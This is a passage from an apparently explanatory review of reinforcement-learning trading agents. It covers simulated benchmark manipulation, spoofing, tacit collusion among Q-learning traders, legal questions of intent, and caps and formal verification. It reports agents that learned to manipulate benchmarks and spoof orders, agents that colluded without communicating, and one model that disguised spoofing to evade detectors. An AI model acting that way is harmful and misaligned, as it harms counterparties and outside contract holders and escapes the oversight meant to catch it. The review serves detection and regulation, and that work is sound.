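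*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) studies how this works in a simulated market with one asset, an order book, ten background traders and one manipulator. The asset's underlying value fluctuates around 100,000, and each trader sees only a noisy estimate of it. Traders also have private reasons to want more or less of the asset, as a company hedging a risk might. The background traders use "zero-intelligence" strategies. To set a price, they take their own valuation and add or subtract a random profit margin. They accept another trader's quote if it gives them enough of the profit they want.

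When trading ends, the simulator calculates the benchmark as the volume-weighted average price:

benchmark = Σ (price × quantity) / Σ quantity

Every trade is for a single unit, so this is simply the average price of all trades. The researchers chose the formula because earlier theoretical work had found it fairly robust. The background traders have no interest in the result. The manipulator does, because its score has two parts:

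total gain = trading gain + ψ × benchmark

Here ψ is the manipulator's outside holding, either 40 or −40. When ψ is 40, the manipulator gains 40 points for each point the benchmark rises, so a rise of 50, or 0.05% of the asset's average value, offsets a trading loss of 2,000.

In the 2019 version, people wrote the manipulative strategy. The manipulator set prices as the background traders did, then shifted them in the direction that helped its holding. It could choose one of four shift sizes or no shift. Shearer and colleagues searched for equilibria, in which no trader would gain by switching to another available strategy, and simulated each combination of strategies at least 50,000 times. They tested six settings that differed in volatility, level of information, and whether the manipulator's holding gained from a higher or lower benchmark. In each setting, they found an equilibrium in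 which the manipulator used the second-largest shift.

The later version, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), added strategies generated by deep RL (RL with neural networks). Training now determined the manipulator's orders, while the background traders kept their simple strategies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey of risks from interacting AI systems, describes the result as an agent that was trained to maximise profit and learned to manipulate the benchmark.

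### Who gained and who lost

Both versions found that the manipulator lost money on its trades, because it had to trade at prices that did not match its own valuation, but gained more than that on its outside holding. The background traders also gained, because the manipulator offered them unusually good prices, so they had no reason to avoid it.

The combined gains from trading still fell. The good prices drew background traders into positions they would not otherwise have wanted, so the asset ended up with traders who valued it less. The main losers were outside the market, on the other side of contracts that depend on the benchmark. Shearer and colleagues did not simulate these people, but inferred their losses by assuming that whatever one side of such a contract gains, the other side loses.

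The conduct is hard to detect from complaints because everyone who traded with the agent was better off on average, and the people who lost money may never have traded in that market.

### Why the strategy emerged

The researchers set out to study manipulation and deliberately gave the agent a stake in the benchmark. They did not explicitly reward manipulation, and the agent learned the manipulative orders on its own. A firm could create the same incentive by accident if it rewarded an agent for the profit of a whole portfolio that happened to contain a contract tied to a benchmark.

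An agent with no outside stake can also profit from moving prices. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) studied this in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* They used a standard model of market impact in which each trade has a temporary effect, which changes only the price of that trade, and a permanent effect, which stays in the price afterwards. The permanent effect is not proportional to the trade's size, and they showed that this allows strategies that profit from the trader's own influence on the price.

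The researchers compared an RL agent that was given no model of the market with a method that was given the correct equations and only had to estimate their parameters. Both used the same amount of simulated data. At intermediate volatility, the RL agent found profitable manipulation even with little data, and it did better than the other method when estimation errors mattered. At low volatility, the other method did better. At high volatility, neither found profitable manipulation, probably because random price moves hid the effect of the trader's own orders.

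The result matters for firms that retrain their agents, because an agent that shows no sign of manipulation after training in a turbulent market might learn to manipulate the benchmark when it is retrained on calmer data a few months later.

An agent trained only on recorded prices gets no reward for moving the market. A simulator that models market impact does reward this, so an agent can learn there to exploit its own price moves, but developers can see the behavior before the agent trades on an exchange.

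### What a reviewer could have seen

A reviewer would have learned little from the code, which contains a learning algorithm and a list of permitted actions, each legal on its own.

The reward was the most useful thing to review in the benchmark experiment. It contains the term ψ × benchmark, so anyone who knows that the agent also trades in the market behind the benchmark can see the incentive to manipulate it before training starts. Inside a firm, the term might be harder to spot, because another desk could hold the contract and the reward might include it only as part of "portfolio profit". A reviewer would have to ask what the portfolio contains.

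Test results reveal the strategy only if developers split the profit by source. They should investigate an agent that repeatedly loses money on its trades but profits from a contract linked to them. Developers could also train a second agent with no stake in the benchmark, or with the opposite stake, and compare the two agents' orders. If one agent consistently overpays and the other consistently sells too cheaply, the stake is the likely reason.

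Each order would have looked ordinary on its own. A pattern appears only across many orders from the same trader, and public market data do not show who placed which order. The exchange has that information, but it may not know about a contract held elsewhere. That leaves the firm itself, or a regulator able to combine data from several markets, to detect the manipulation. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024), a University of Hamburg law dissertation, lists the lack of cross-market supervision among the weaknesses of the EU's system.

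### Whose intent?

Many rules against manipulation depend on the trader's intent, and it is unclear what would count as intent if an agent like this traded on a real exchange. US law, for example, defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, has added that reckless trading does not count as spoofing. If a firm trained an agent only to make a profit and the agent learned to spoof, a prosecutor might find nobody with the required intent. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) thought that such accidental spoofing might not violate the current rules.

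Azzutti examines the problem in EU law, with deep RL as the main case. He distinguishes four situations by how much people are involved. An AI system may be the victim of someone else's manipulation, may disrupt the market as an unintended side effect, may serve a person who misuses it on purpose, or may manipulate the market autonomously. The benchmark agent could belong in either of the last two. A firm that put the benchmark in the reward in order to move it would be misusing the agent. If the firm rewarded only portfolio profit, the manipulation would be autonomous, though the agent's orders could be the same in both cases.

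Besides the problem of intent, Azzutti finds that causation and negligence are hard to establish when a system is opaque and acts without instructions. Negligence is difficult because it depends on what someone could have foreseen. He argues that RL agents can manipulate markets, or even collude tacitly, regardless of what anyone intended. His remedies include a definition of manipulation centred on harm and several layers of liability, with both criminal and administrative penalties.

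The law can prohibit manipulation without requiring proof of intent, and the EU already does so in part. Its Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, as well as conduct that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. Neither prohibition requires proof of intent, though the criminal rules in a companion directive do. The gap left by requiring intent is therefore narrower in the EU than in US spoofing law, and lies mainly in criminal cases.

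Rules based on effects have their own weakness, because every large order affects the price. A pension fund that sells heavily just before a benchmark is calculated may lower it as much as a manipulator would. EU law allows a defence if the trader had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice, but applying it again requires knowing why the orders were sent, and a neural network's orders come without stated reasons. An investigator applying a test based on harm would also have to look for victims beyond the manipulator's trading partners, who made money in the simulation.

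Liability for negligence depends on what the firm should have done, so it can be established without attributing intent to the policy. This suits the case of the benchmark agent, because the firm chose the reward and a competent reviewer could have foreseen the result by reading it. It also fits the view of Hall of the Bank of England that managers are responsible for the complex engines they choose. Spoofing that arises from an ordinary profit reward is harder to foresee, although firms have less excuse for failing to foresee it now that researchers have published examples. Negligence requires a standard of care, meaning some agreement on what a careful firm does. One possible standard is that firms penalise manipulation during training.

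### Teaching an agent not to spoof

Byrd tested this in a simulated market with 500 zero-intelligence traders and 500 traders that compared the price with their own valuation. The market also had ten high-frequency traders that predicted short-term price moves from the order book, so false orders could mislead them. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and let it trade, then trained a neural network to distinguish the program's orders from those of other traders. The network took 20 consecutive actions by one trader and gave a score between 0 (normal) and 1 (spoofing). On data held out from training, it missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 others.

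Byrd next trained an agent using Q-learning. Its reward was the profit on each completed trade, minus a small fee for every message to the exchange. Byrd did not steer it towards spoofing, but he chose its permitted actions so that it could either trade honestly or spoof, and it learned to spoof, as he expected. A version that could not cancel orders never spoofed and made a modest profit.

Byrd then used the detector to discourage spoofing, in two ways. The first reduces the reward for a profitable trade according to the detector's score Θ:

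penalised reward = reward × (1 − Θ)

A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 therefore counts as $100. The second method changes how the agent chooses actions and leaves the reward unchanged. Before each step, the detector scores the sequence that each possible action would produce, and the agent becomes less likely to choose suspicious actions.

The table shows average results per simulated day. The last column gives the average loss of a high-frequency trader, excluding the one with the fastest connection, whose results Byrd lists separately.

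| Trading program | Profit | Detector score | Loss per high-frequency trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| RL, cannot cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Hand-written spoofing rule | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| RL, no penalty | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| RL, penalised reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| RL, penalised actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

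Both penalties cut the detector score by about 90% or more, and the agent kept roughly a third of its profit. They also removed the unpenalised agent's rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when other traders accepted its false orders. He concludes that the penalised agents made good profits without learning to spoof.

The last column gives reason for doubt. The penalised agents earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule, and the high-frequency traders, whom spoofing hurts, lost about 50 times as much against them as against the honest rule. The agents had more actions available than either honest program and may have found a legitimate use for the extra ones. But they may also have kept misleading the high-frequency traders in ways that the detector scored as normal. The experiment can't show whether they did, because Byrd defines spoofing as a high detector score.

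Another weakness of the penalty is that it can shrink a profit but never turn it into a loss. The hand-written spoofing rule earned 94 times as much as the honest one, so the detector would have to give a score of about 0.99 at the moment of profit to make spoofing less rewarding than honest trading. The other method multiplies the estimated value of an action by 1 − Θ. If that value is negative, the multiplication brings it closer to zero and makes the suspicious action more likely. A fixed fine for each detected sequence would avoid both problems, but it would also punish honest trades that the detector flags by mistake.

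### Patterns the detector was not built for

Byrd acknowledges that his method can inhibit only the behaviour it recognises. The detector was trained on one hand-written spoofer. It also gave high scores to the spoofing rule and the RL agent, so it recognised more than exact copies, but both used much the same building blocks as that spoofer. Its only inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or to sell. Byrd left out prices and sizes because they did not improve accuracy in the simulator, but they might matter a great deal for detecting other forms of manipulation.

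The benchmark agent shows how narrow such a detector is. The agent's orders are meant to trade, and the reason for them lies in a contract outside the detector's data. Byrd's later paper, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), studies an RL trading agent that also controls a language model and can post to a social media feed that other simulated traders read. A detector trained on sequences of orders would miss those posts.

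Training against a detector may also teach the agent to avoid detection, because the most rewarding strategy is then whichever profitable one the detector misses. An earlier order-placing model by Wang and Wellman learned both to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as legitimate market making, according to *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* adds that the spoofing lost some of its effect as it adapted to improving detectors. Even an imperfect detector can therefore reduce the damage, though the survey cautions that more sophisticated strategies could still emerge.

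A low score from the detector used in training is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour. A reviewer needs a second detector that was not used in training, and should also check who loses money when the agent makes money. Byrd recommends using several detectors for different kinds of misconduct and suggests that regulators could require them. Another idea, from the Bank of England, is to train programs on the regulator's rule book.

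Distribution shift can also make detectors less accurate. Honest traders may cancel and replace far more orders when prices start to jump, and a detector trained on calm markets could flag this as spoofing. Using that detector in training would then discourage the agent from updating its quotes just when the old ones have become dangerous. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce these errors but let more real spoofing through. When the market changes, a firm would have to retest the detector as well as the agent.

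### From the simulator to an exchange

The incentives in these experiments clearly exist in real markets, and the strategies the agents discover in a simulator also work there. People manipulated benchmarks and spoofed long before RL, and regulators fined six banks more than $5 billion for rigging exchange rates. Byrd notes that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one of them with a $920 million settlement.

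The size of these profits and losses depends on victims who never adapt. In Byrd's market, the high-frequency traders lost an average of more than $750,000 each per day to the unpenalised agent's disruption and kept trading in the same way. Real firms would soon change their models or stop trading. The nine traders in the table's last column lost about $6.8 million a day between them. The agent made about $62,000 of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand slower traders, who had done nothing to earn it.

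Background traders in the benchmark market can respond only by choosing among five variants of one simple strategy. With eleven traders, each trade also has a large effect on the average. A benchmark based on thousands of trades would be much more expensive to move, although a real contract could also be much larger than the simulated one. Shearer and colleagues acknowledge that real benchmarks often use more complicated formulas, which may be easier or harder to manipulate. They also say their hand-written manipulator was probably not the most effective one possible.

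Simulator results are therefore more useful for finding manipulation than for ruling it out. If an agent learns to manipulate prices in a simulator, its developers know that their reward and list of actions allow it, and they can change both before the agent trades with real money. If the agent doesn't learn to manipulate them, the simulated traders may have been impossible to fool, or the market may have been too volatile for the agent to detect its own effect on prices.

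## Learned collusion among simulated traders

Several learned policies can distort a price together just by competing less, even if none of them sends a false order or has an outside bet. Competitors collude when they agree to compete less and share the higher profits. People usually have to talk to each other to arrange this, but in simulations learning programs have reached the same result without communicating.

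### From shop prices to asset prices

The first evidence came from simulated sellers of goods. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in a market with a few competitors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, reports that the programs learned to charge more than sellers would under competition. If one program cut its price, a rival did too, and prices then gradually returned to the high level, according to *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025). The prospect of such a price war makes undercutting less attractive.

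Collusion is harder for traders in a financial market than for shops, which can see each other's prices. A trader sees only the market price, which reflects everyone's orders. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning traders would collude anyway. The latest version is a working paper from July 2025, by which time the *American Economic Review* had invited them to revise and resubmit it.

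### A market with two informed agents

In each round of the simulation, participants trade a new asset that pays out its true value at the end of the round, much like an option about to expire. The market has four kinds of participants:

- Informed traders know the true value exactly. In the main experiments these are two Q-learning agents.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the value.
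- Inattentive investors, such as a pension fund hedging a risk, ignore news. They buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the informed and noise traders but can't tell them apart. It sets a price that keeps its own inventory small and stays close to the true value.

An agent's profit is the true value minus the price, times the number of shares it buys. Suppose the asset is usually worth $100, both agents know that it is worth $112 today, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. (The figures are invented, but the order sizes follow from the paper's formulas.)

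| Shares bought by each agent | Price | Profit of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 (competition) | $108 | $1,600 and $1,600 |
| 300 and 300 (cartel) | $106 | $1,800 and $1,800 |
| 400 and 300 (one deviates) | $107 | $2,000 and $1,500 |

The agents do best together if each buys 300 shares, but either can then earn $200 more by buying 400. Dou and colleagues measure where the agents end up between competition and a full cartel:

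Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. A profit of $1,750 each would score 0.75.

Each agent's state consists of the last round's price, the last round's true value and the current true value. The agents use the same Q-learning rule as the share seller, with a step size α of 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.95. With 31 price levels, ten possible values and 15 order sizes, each agent's table has 46,500 estimates. The agents choose at random at first and gradually shift to the action with the highest estimate. A run ends when neither agent's policy has changed for a million rounds. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times.

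### Holding back under threat

In the first experiment, noise was about a thousandth of an agent's typical order. The agents scored about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than they would have under competition. In the example, each would buy 350 shares and the price would be $107.

The agents reached this result in stages. Early on, both chose at random, and large orders earned the most against a random opponent. Both therefore learned to place large orders, which pushed the price close to the true value and left little profit. Their estimates of the profit from large orders fell until small orders looked better in one kind of state, where the last price had moved only moderately towards the true value. If both agents then placed small orders, the price again moved only moderately, which led back to the same kind of state. After a strong price move, large orders still looked best.

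The agents learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They hold back until the price moves too far, then trade heavily for a while. In the example, the agent that deviates gains $200, but two rounds of competition afterwards would cost it $400. The heavy trading therefore works as a punishment, although the agents do not model their rivals and respond only to the last price and value.

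Dou and colleagues checked this in three ways. They first added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the agents. An order 0.25% the size of an agent's average order had no effect on the next round. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the agents trade more heavily, by similar amounts. They responded more weakly one round later.

Next, one agent was forced to trade more than it had learned to. It made an extra profit in that round at the other agent's expense. In the following round both agents traded heavily, and both earned less than usual.

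In the final experiment, agents trained without access to the last price had their score fall to zero. This is the best evidence that the high profits depended on the price trigger.

### Caution without a threat

The second experiment used more noise, roughly the size of an agent's typical order. The agents could learn little about each other's trading from the last price, but they still earned more than under competition.

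Dou and colleagues attribute the collusion to a bias in learning. Suppose an agent places a large buy order and the noise traders happen to buy at the same time. The price overshoots, the agent takes a heavy loss, and its estimate for large orders drops sharply. It then stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. After a lucky gain, the agent repeats the order and the estimate comes back down. Bad luck lowers the estimates for large orders the most, so the agent tends to discard them. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity". Because each agent places smaller orders, the other earns more.

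When the researchers forced one agent to deviate in the high-noise market, it again gained at the other's expense. But it returned to its usual orders in the next round, and the other agent did not react. The researchers also made the agents more patient by raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95. At low noise this increased the score, as one would expect if a threat of future losses held the agents back. At high noise it had almost no effect.

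The evidence for over-pruning is weaker than the evidence for the price trigger, because agents could score high by picking permitted orders at random. The permitted orders run from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one (290 to 410 shares in the example). By the paper's formulas, agents that picked from this list at random would score about 0.68 and earn about 53 per round in the paper's units, compared with 49 under competition and the 54 that Dou and colleagues report for the high-noise market. Agents that learned almost nothing would therefore look nearly as collusive as agents with a bias towards caution. The low-noise result doesn't have this problem, since the agents that could not see the last price scored zero with the same list.

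Scores were lowest at intermediate noise. Dou and colleagues still found profits above the competitive level at intermediate noise, but *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the outcome as collusive only at low and high noise. In a market with few inattentive investors, the second route appeared even when noise was low. The market maker in such a market concentrates on inferring the true value from orders, so the agents must trade cautiously to hide what they know, and the price carries too little information for a trigger.

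### Who pays for it

The table shows average profits per round in four of the simulated markets. The market maker roughly broke even in all of them.

| Market | Each agent | Inattentive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise (0.1) | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| High noise (100) | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| Very high noise (250) | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |
| Few inattentive investors, noise of 2 | 0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

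Most of these losses would also occur under competition, because the agents know the true value and the others don't. At low noise, the two agents would take about 98 from the inattentive investors if they competed, and collusion adds the other 10.

Prices also become less informative. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness as the variance of the informed traders' orders divided by that of the noise traders' orders. If each agent buys 350 shares instead of 400, and reduces its orders in the same proportion whatever the news, the measure falls by 23%. The gap between price and true value grows from $4 to $5. Liquidity, which the researchers measure by how little a noise order changes the market maker's inventory, also falls as collusion increases. These effects have the same direction on both routes.

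### Testing one agent at a time

A supervisor who tested either agent alone would find little to object to, because it places modest orders, makes steady profits and cancels no orders. In a test on recorded prices, its restraint would look like a sensible effort to limit market impact. Goldstein argues that analysing each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because the algorithms learn from an environment that includes other algorithms.

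Looking for communication doesn't help detect this collusion, because the agents exchange no messages and their code contains no instruction to cooperate. Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally relied on evidence of communication or intent to detect collusion, assuming that people could hardly sustain it otherwise. Regulators and researchers also have no data on which firms use which algorithms, so they can't easily search market data for this kind of collusion.

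Forcing an agent to deviate can expose the price trigger, but only if the tester runs the agents together. A firm does not have its competitors' policies, so an exchange or a regulator would have to collect all the policies and run the test. At high noise, the test would detect nothing because the agents do not punish deviations.

Another test would look for profits the agent has missed. The tester freezes one agent and retrains the other with more random exploration. In the example, an agent facing a rival that buys 350 shares can raise its profit from $1,750 to about $1,800 by buying 410. If retraining finds this gain and the rival does not retaliate, the agent was too cautious before retraining. A firm would have a commercial reason to run this test, and acting on the result would weaken the collusion. But the gain is only 3%, and the noise that caused the agent's error would also make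 the gain hard to measure.

Even a visible punishment doesn't prove that programs are colluding. A colluding seller should punish price cuts and welcome price rises. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites evidence that standard Q-learning programs punish both. Similarly, in *Beyond Human Intervention*, one program lowered its price after the researchers forced the other to raise its price. Such programs may be reacting to any unusual state, in which case the reaction isn't a threat aimed at deviators. In their main tests, Dou and colleagues always forced an agent to trade more heavily. Forcing an agent to trade less would help show whether its rival reacts only to deviations that hurt it.

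Some critics reject the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. Economists also disagree about the definition. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), which studies two RL agents trading the same asset, quotes a definition that requires a scheme of rewards and punishments, which over-pruning would not meet. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results, with agents earning more than they would under competition even though each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition. Brown's objection matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but other traders get the same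 worse prices whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

The choice of remedy also depends on which of the two routes led to collusion. A regulator could limit the agents' memory so that they can't react to past prices, which should disable the trigger. But Dou and colleagues warn that this could make over-pruning worse.

### If the noise changes after training

Dou and colleagues did not test a permanent change in the noise level after training. The noise level differed between their experiments but stayed the same within each one, and their shocks lasted a single round. Earlier simulations of pricing programs also typically assume an unchanging environment, according to *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), which studies such programs when demand varies.

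The paper's results still allow a rough prediction for frozen policies. The researchers fitted a theoretical strategy to the behaviour of two agents that had learned the price trigger in a calm market. The fitted trigger was 2.8 standard deviations of noise from the expected price, so noise alone would cross it in about one round in 400. If the noise tripled and the trigger stayed where it was, noise would cross it in about one round in six. The agents would then often punish deviations that had not happened. Collusion would weaken, and a supervisor would see bursts of heavy trading with no obvious cause.

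If a noisy market became calm, agents with frozen policies would probably keep ignoring the last price and placing small orders, as they had learned to do. Their extra profits could therefore outlast the noise that produced them. Retraining might remove the excessive caution if the agents explored enough, but in a calm market they could then learn the price trigger instead. If a forced-deviation test showed no punishment before retraining, that result would no longer apply afterward.

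### Would real trading programs learn this?

Goldstein considers the simulation results quite credible for real markets because AI agents, unlike people in a laboratory, don't know whether they are in an experiment. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its market, and the simulated one is very simple. Both agents know the exact value of the asset, for example, and no third trader with the same information can compete their profits away.

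The agents are simple too. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) objects that most research on algorithmic collusion uses Q-learning, although there is no evidence that this method is particularly important or widespread in pricing. It also cites a study in which Q-learning programs with enough random exploration did not collude. Dou and colleagues reply that many more advanced methods build on Q-learning and that over-pruning is a general feature of RL. Their experiments can't show that over-pruning is general, because they used only tables of estimates, and the researchers call for tests with deep RL.

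In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a second working paper from 2025, the same researchers tested more capable agents, with modules for planning ahead, and added investors who buy when prices rise. The agents learned to push the price up together and then sell, again without communicating. This kind of cooperation is harder to sustain. Once a large bubble exists, each agent has an incentive to abandon the plan, and if no bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a deviator. The simpler Q-learning agents did not produce this pattern, according to Goldstein, so in this setting greater ability made the problem worse.

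Training time is a more serious obstacle. The runs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during exchange hours, the shortest would last more than three years and the longest more than 8,000. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains part of the delay for pricing algorithms. While a rival still acts at random, it will not punish a program for undercutting, so the program has no reason to cooperate and collusion can begin only after most random exploration has ended.

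Dou and colleagues respond that hedge funds often train execution policies in simulators, where many rounds are easy to run. That makes the training practical, but the agents in the study trained against each other, whereas competing firms would train theirs separately, against whatever opponents each firm's simulator contains. Policies trained separately might not collude when they first trade against each other on an exchange.

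Pricing agents built on language models may be able to collude without the long training that Q-learning programs need, because the models are already trained on large amounts of text. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish et al., 2024) found that such agents set prices in a manner consistent with collusion without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that Q-learning programs have a second weakness, which is that competitors may be able to exploit them. The results for language models show that collusion doesn't always require long training, but they come from pricing agents and don't show that a learned trading policy could collude without it.

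Collusion may also depend on the agents being alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested this for pricing. Two identical language-model agents reached sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds, but sustained collusion did not emerge when one of them faced a Q-learning program. Dou and colleagues also tested agents that learned at different speeds, but all were Q-learners. Real trading firms use different data, models and reward functions, which should make collusion harder. This protection would weaken if many firms bought the same model or trained on the same data. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that such agents may share their errors. Over-pruning is a shared error that is profitable.

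As Dou and colleagues increased the number of agents from two to nine, both the price trigger and over-pruning became less profitable, although at low noise the decline started only from four agents. Liquidity improved and prices became more informative. A busy market with dozens of independent informed traders should therefore be safer than the simulated one. Nine traders may still be realistic for some markets, since the AFM has expressed concern about trading that a few firms dominate.

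## Limiting what an agent may do and proving it

Developers can't test a policy against every market or every competitor, but they can decide in advance which actions it may take. A policy that can only sell, for example, can't build up a large position by buying, whatever the market does. Developers can also prove that a policy will stay within some limits for every input in a stated range.

### Execution agents at two banks

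*Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018) reported that JPMorgan was running the second generation of an RL engine that placed live limit orders, which wait in the order book if nobody accepts their price at once. The client had already decided what to trade and how much, so the engine only had to make the trade at a good price, a much narrower task than making money.

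Even this task offers too many choices to search freely. The researchers estimate that a game of chess lasts about 40 steps and a game of Go about 200, while an agent that reconsiders its orders every second takes 3,600 steps in an hour. Each step can combine several orders with different prices and sizes. The team therefore restricted the set of actions and divided the work among several policies. Some learned short-term skills, such as placing an order that trades immediately or one that waits. Policies with a longer horizon then learned to combine these skills.

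An agent can learn from bad results to avoid some actions, such as placing a large order that moves the price against it. It can't learn from results that an action is prohibited, so Bacoyannis and colleagues argue that developers must impose such rules themselves. In Byrd's experiment, for example, the agent found spoofing very profitable.

The JPMorgan team thought that dividing the agent into parts made its decisions easier to understand, but they listed as an open question how agents could take on harder problems without becoming impossible to explain. They acknowledged that their simulators reproduced only some properties of real markets. The paper gives no performance figures, and the bank may have replaced the engine since 2018.

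The Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) has publicised its own agent, Aiden, more widely. *About Aiden*, a page from the bank's AI research centre, RBC Borealis, describes a similar task. Aiden has to buy or sell a given number of units for a client within a set period, at prices that compare well with a benchmark. The first version uses the volume-weighted average price. Aiden Arrival, which followed in 2022, uses the market price when the client's order arrives.

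When RBC launched Aiden in October 2020, it claimed that the agent had adapted to the volatility of the Covid pandemic and maintained its performance (Markets Media, *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform*, 2020). This is a bank's claim about its own product. To check it, an outsider would have to compare Aiden's results with those of a conventional algorithm on similar orders in the same weeks. If confirmed, the claim would be valuable evidence, because almost everything else known about RL policies in changed markets comes from backtests and simulators.

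RBC has also said that Aiden Arrival uses more than 300 inputs and explores new ways of trading within "guardrails" (Crowdfund Insider, *RBC Capital Markets Introduces Aiden Arrival, the Second Algorithm on Aiden Platform*, 2022). That word could cover anything from a cap on order size to a person's power to switch the agent off. RBC's statement that the agent gains experience "in real-time" could mean either that its weights change while it trades or that it responds to new inputs with fixed weights. Changing weights would soon put the bank's tests out of date.

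Aiden's current state is hard to judge from outside. In 2021, RBC was preparing to offer it in Europe and planned a portal that would explain its actions to clients in real time, according to Markets Media's *RBC to expand AI based electronic trading platform*. RBC's website lists Aiden under electronic trading, but the name now covers much more. American Banker's 2026 profile *Bobby Grubert is moving AI from a tool to a collaborator* reports that more than 8,000 employees have received Aiden tools and that Aiden has become the foundation of the division's generative AI. The number of users therefore doesn't show how much the RL agent trades, and the profile gives no execution results.

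### What a narrow task rules out

Suppose the share-selling agent may only sell, may sell no more than the pension fund's 10,000 shares, and has to stop after an hour. It can't end up owing shares that the fund doesn't have, and the worst it can do is sell those 10,000 shares badly or fail to sell them. If the developers also let it send only orders that trade immediately, it has nothing to cancel and so can't spoof. Byrd's agent without the ability to cancel orders never spoofed.

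The agent's most expensive mistake was to wait for buyers who never came back and then sell 6,000 shares at once. Developers could prevent this by dividing the decision as JPMorgan did. A hand-written schedule would release 500 shares every three minutes, and the policy would decide only how to place each batch. The schedule would protect the fund in a thin market without robust training, but the policy could no longer trade faster or slower when that would help.

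Limits can also conflict with each other. An agent that may sell 1,000 shares per order and send one order a minute needs six orders to sell 6,000 shares. If it starts three minutes before the deadline, it cannot finish within those limits. Developers should therefore train the policy with its limits in place, so that it can learn to start in time. If they add the limits only after training, the policy faces a different problem from the one it learned to solve.

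### Proving that an order stays below a cap

In formal verification, a person or a program proves mathematically that a policy has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A neural network consists of many simple units, and the method is easiest to follow with just one. Suppose the agent calculates its order size, in thousands of shares, like this:

order = max(0, 2a − b)

Here a is a measure of depth and b a measure of the spread, both rescaled to small numbers. The agent sells more when the book is deep and less when the spread is wide. (The formula and its figures are invented.)

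Suppose a always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The order, 2a − b, is largest when a is highest and b is lowest, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. It is smallest when a is lowest and b is highest, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. These two calculations cover all of the infinitely many combinations of a and b in these ranges. They prove that every order lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and therefore stays below a size cap of 1.2.

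If *a* can reach 0.9, the order can reach 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. The proof no longer applies because the market has moved outside the range it covered, even though the policy hasn't changed. Tests have the same weakness under distribution shift, but a proof's range is explicit, so a simple check on live inputs can raise an alarm as soon as *a* exceeds 0.6.

The developers could get the same cap more cheaply by clipping the order:

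final order = min(1.2, order)

Clipping is an attractive way to enforce a cap because the cap then holds for every input, including ones that nobody foresaw, as long as the clipping code works. This method requires no analysis of the network. EU law requires firms to have certain order limits.

An agent whose orders are clipped to 1,200 shares may still sell that many when it should sell none. Repeated clipped orders can also do great harm, since one order of 1,200 shares every second adds up to more than 4.3 million shares an hour. A limit on the running total would prevent that, and for an execution agent the client's order already sets one. Firms could also count how often the clip applies. If a policy used to reach its cap once a day and now reaches it every minute, its inputs have probably changed.

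Proofs are more useful for behaviour that is harder to enforce by clipping the agent's actions. Developers might want to know whether the share seller always sells at least 100 shares when it is behind schedule, for any spread up to ten cents and any depth between 50 and 500 shares. This property concerns a single decision, so a verification tool can check it from the network alone. If the property fails, the tool can often return a state in which the agent sells too little. The developers would then learn before deployment that the agent waits in thin markets, without having to guess which market conditions to test.

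### Larger networks

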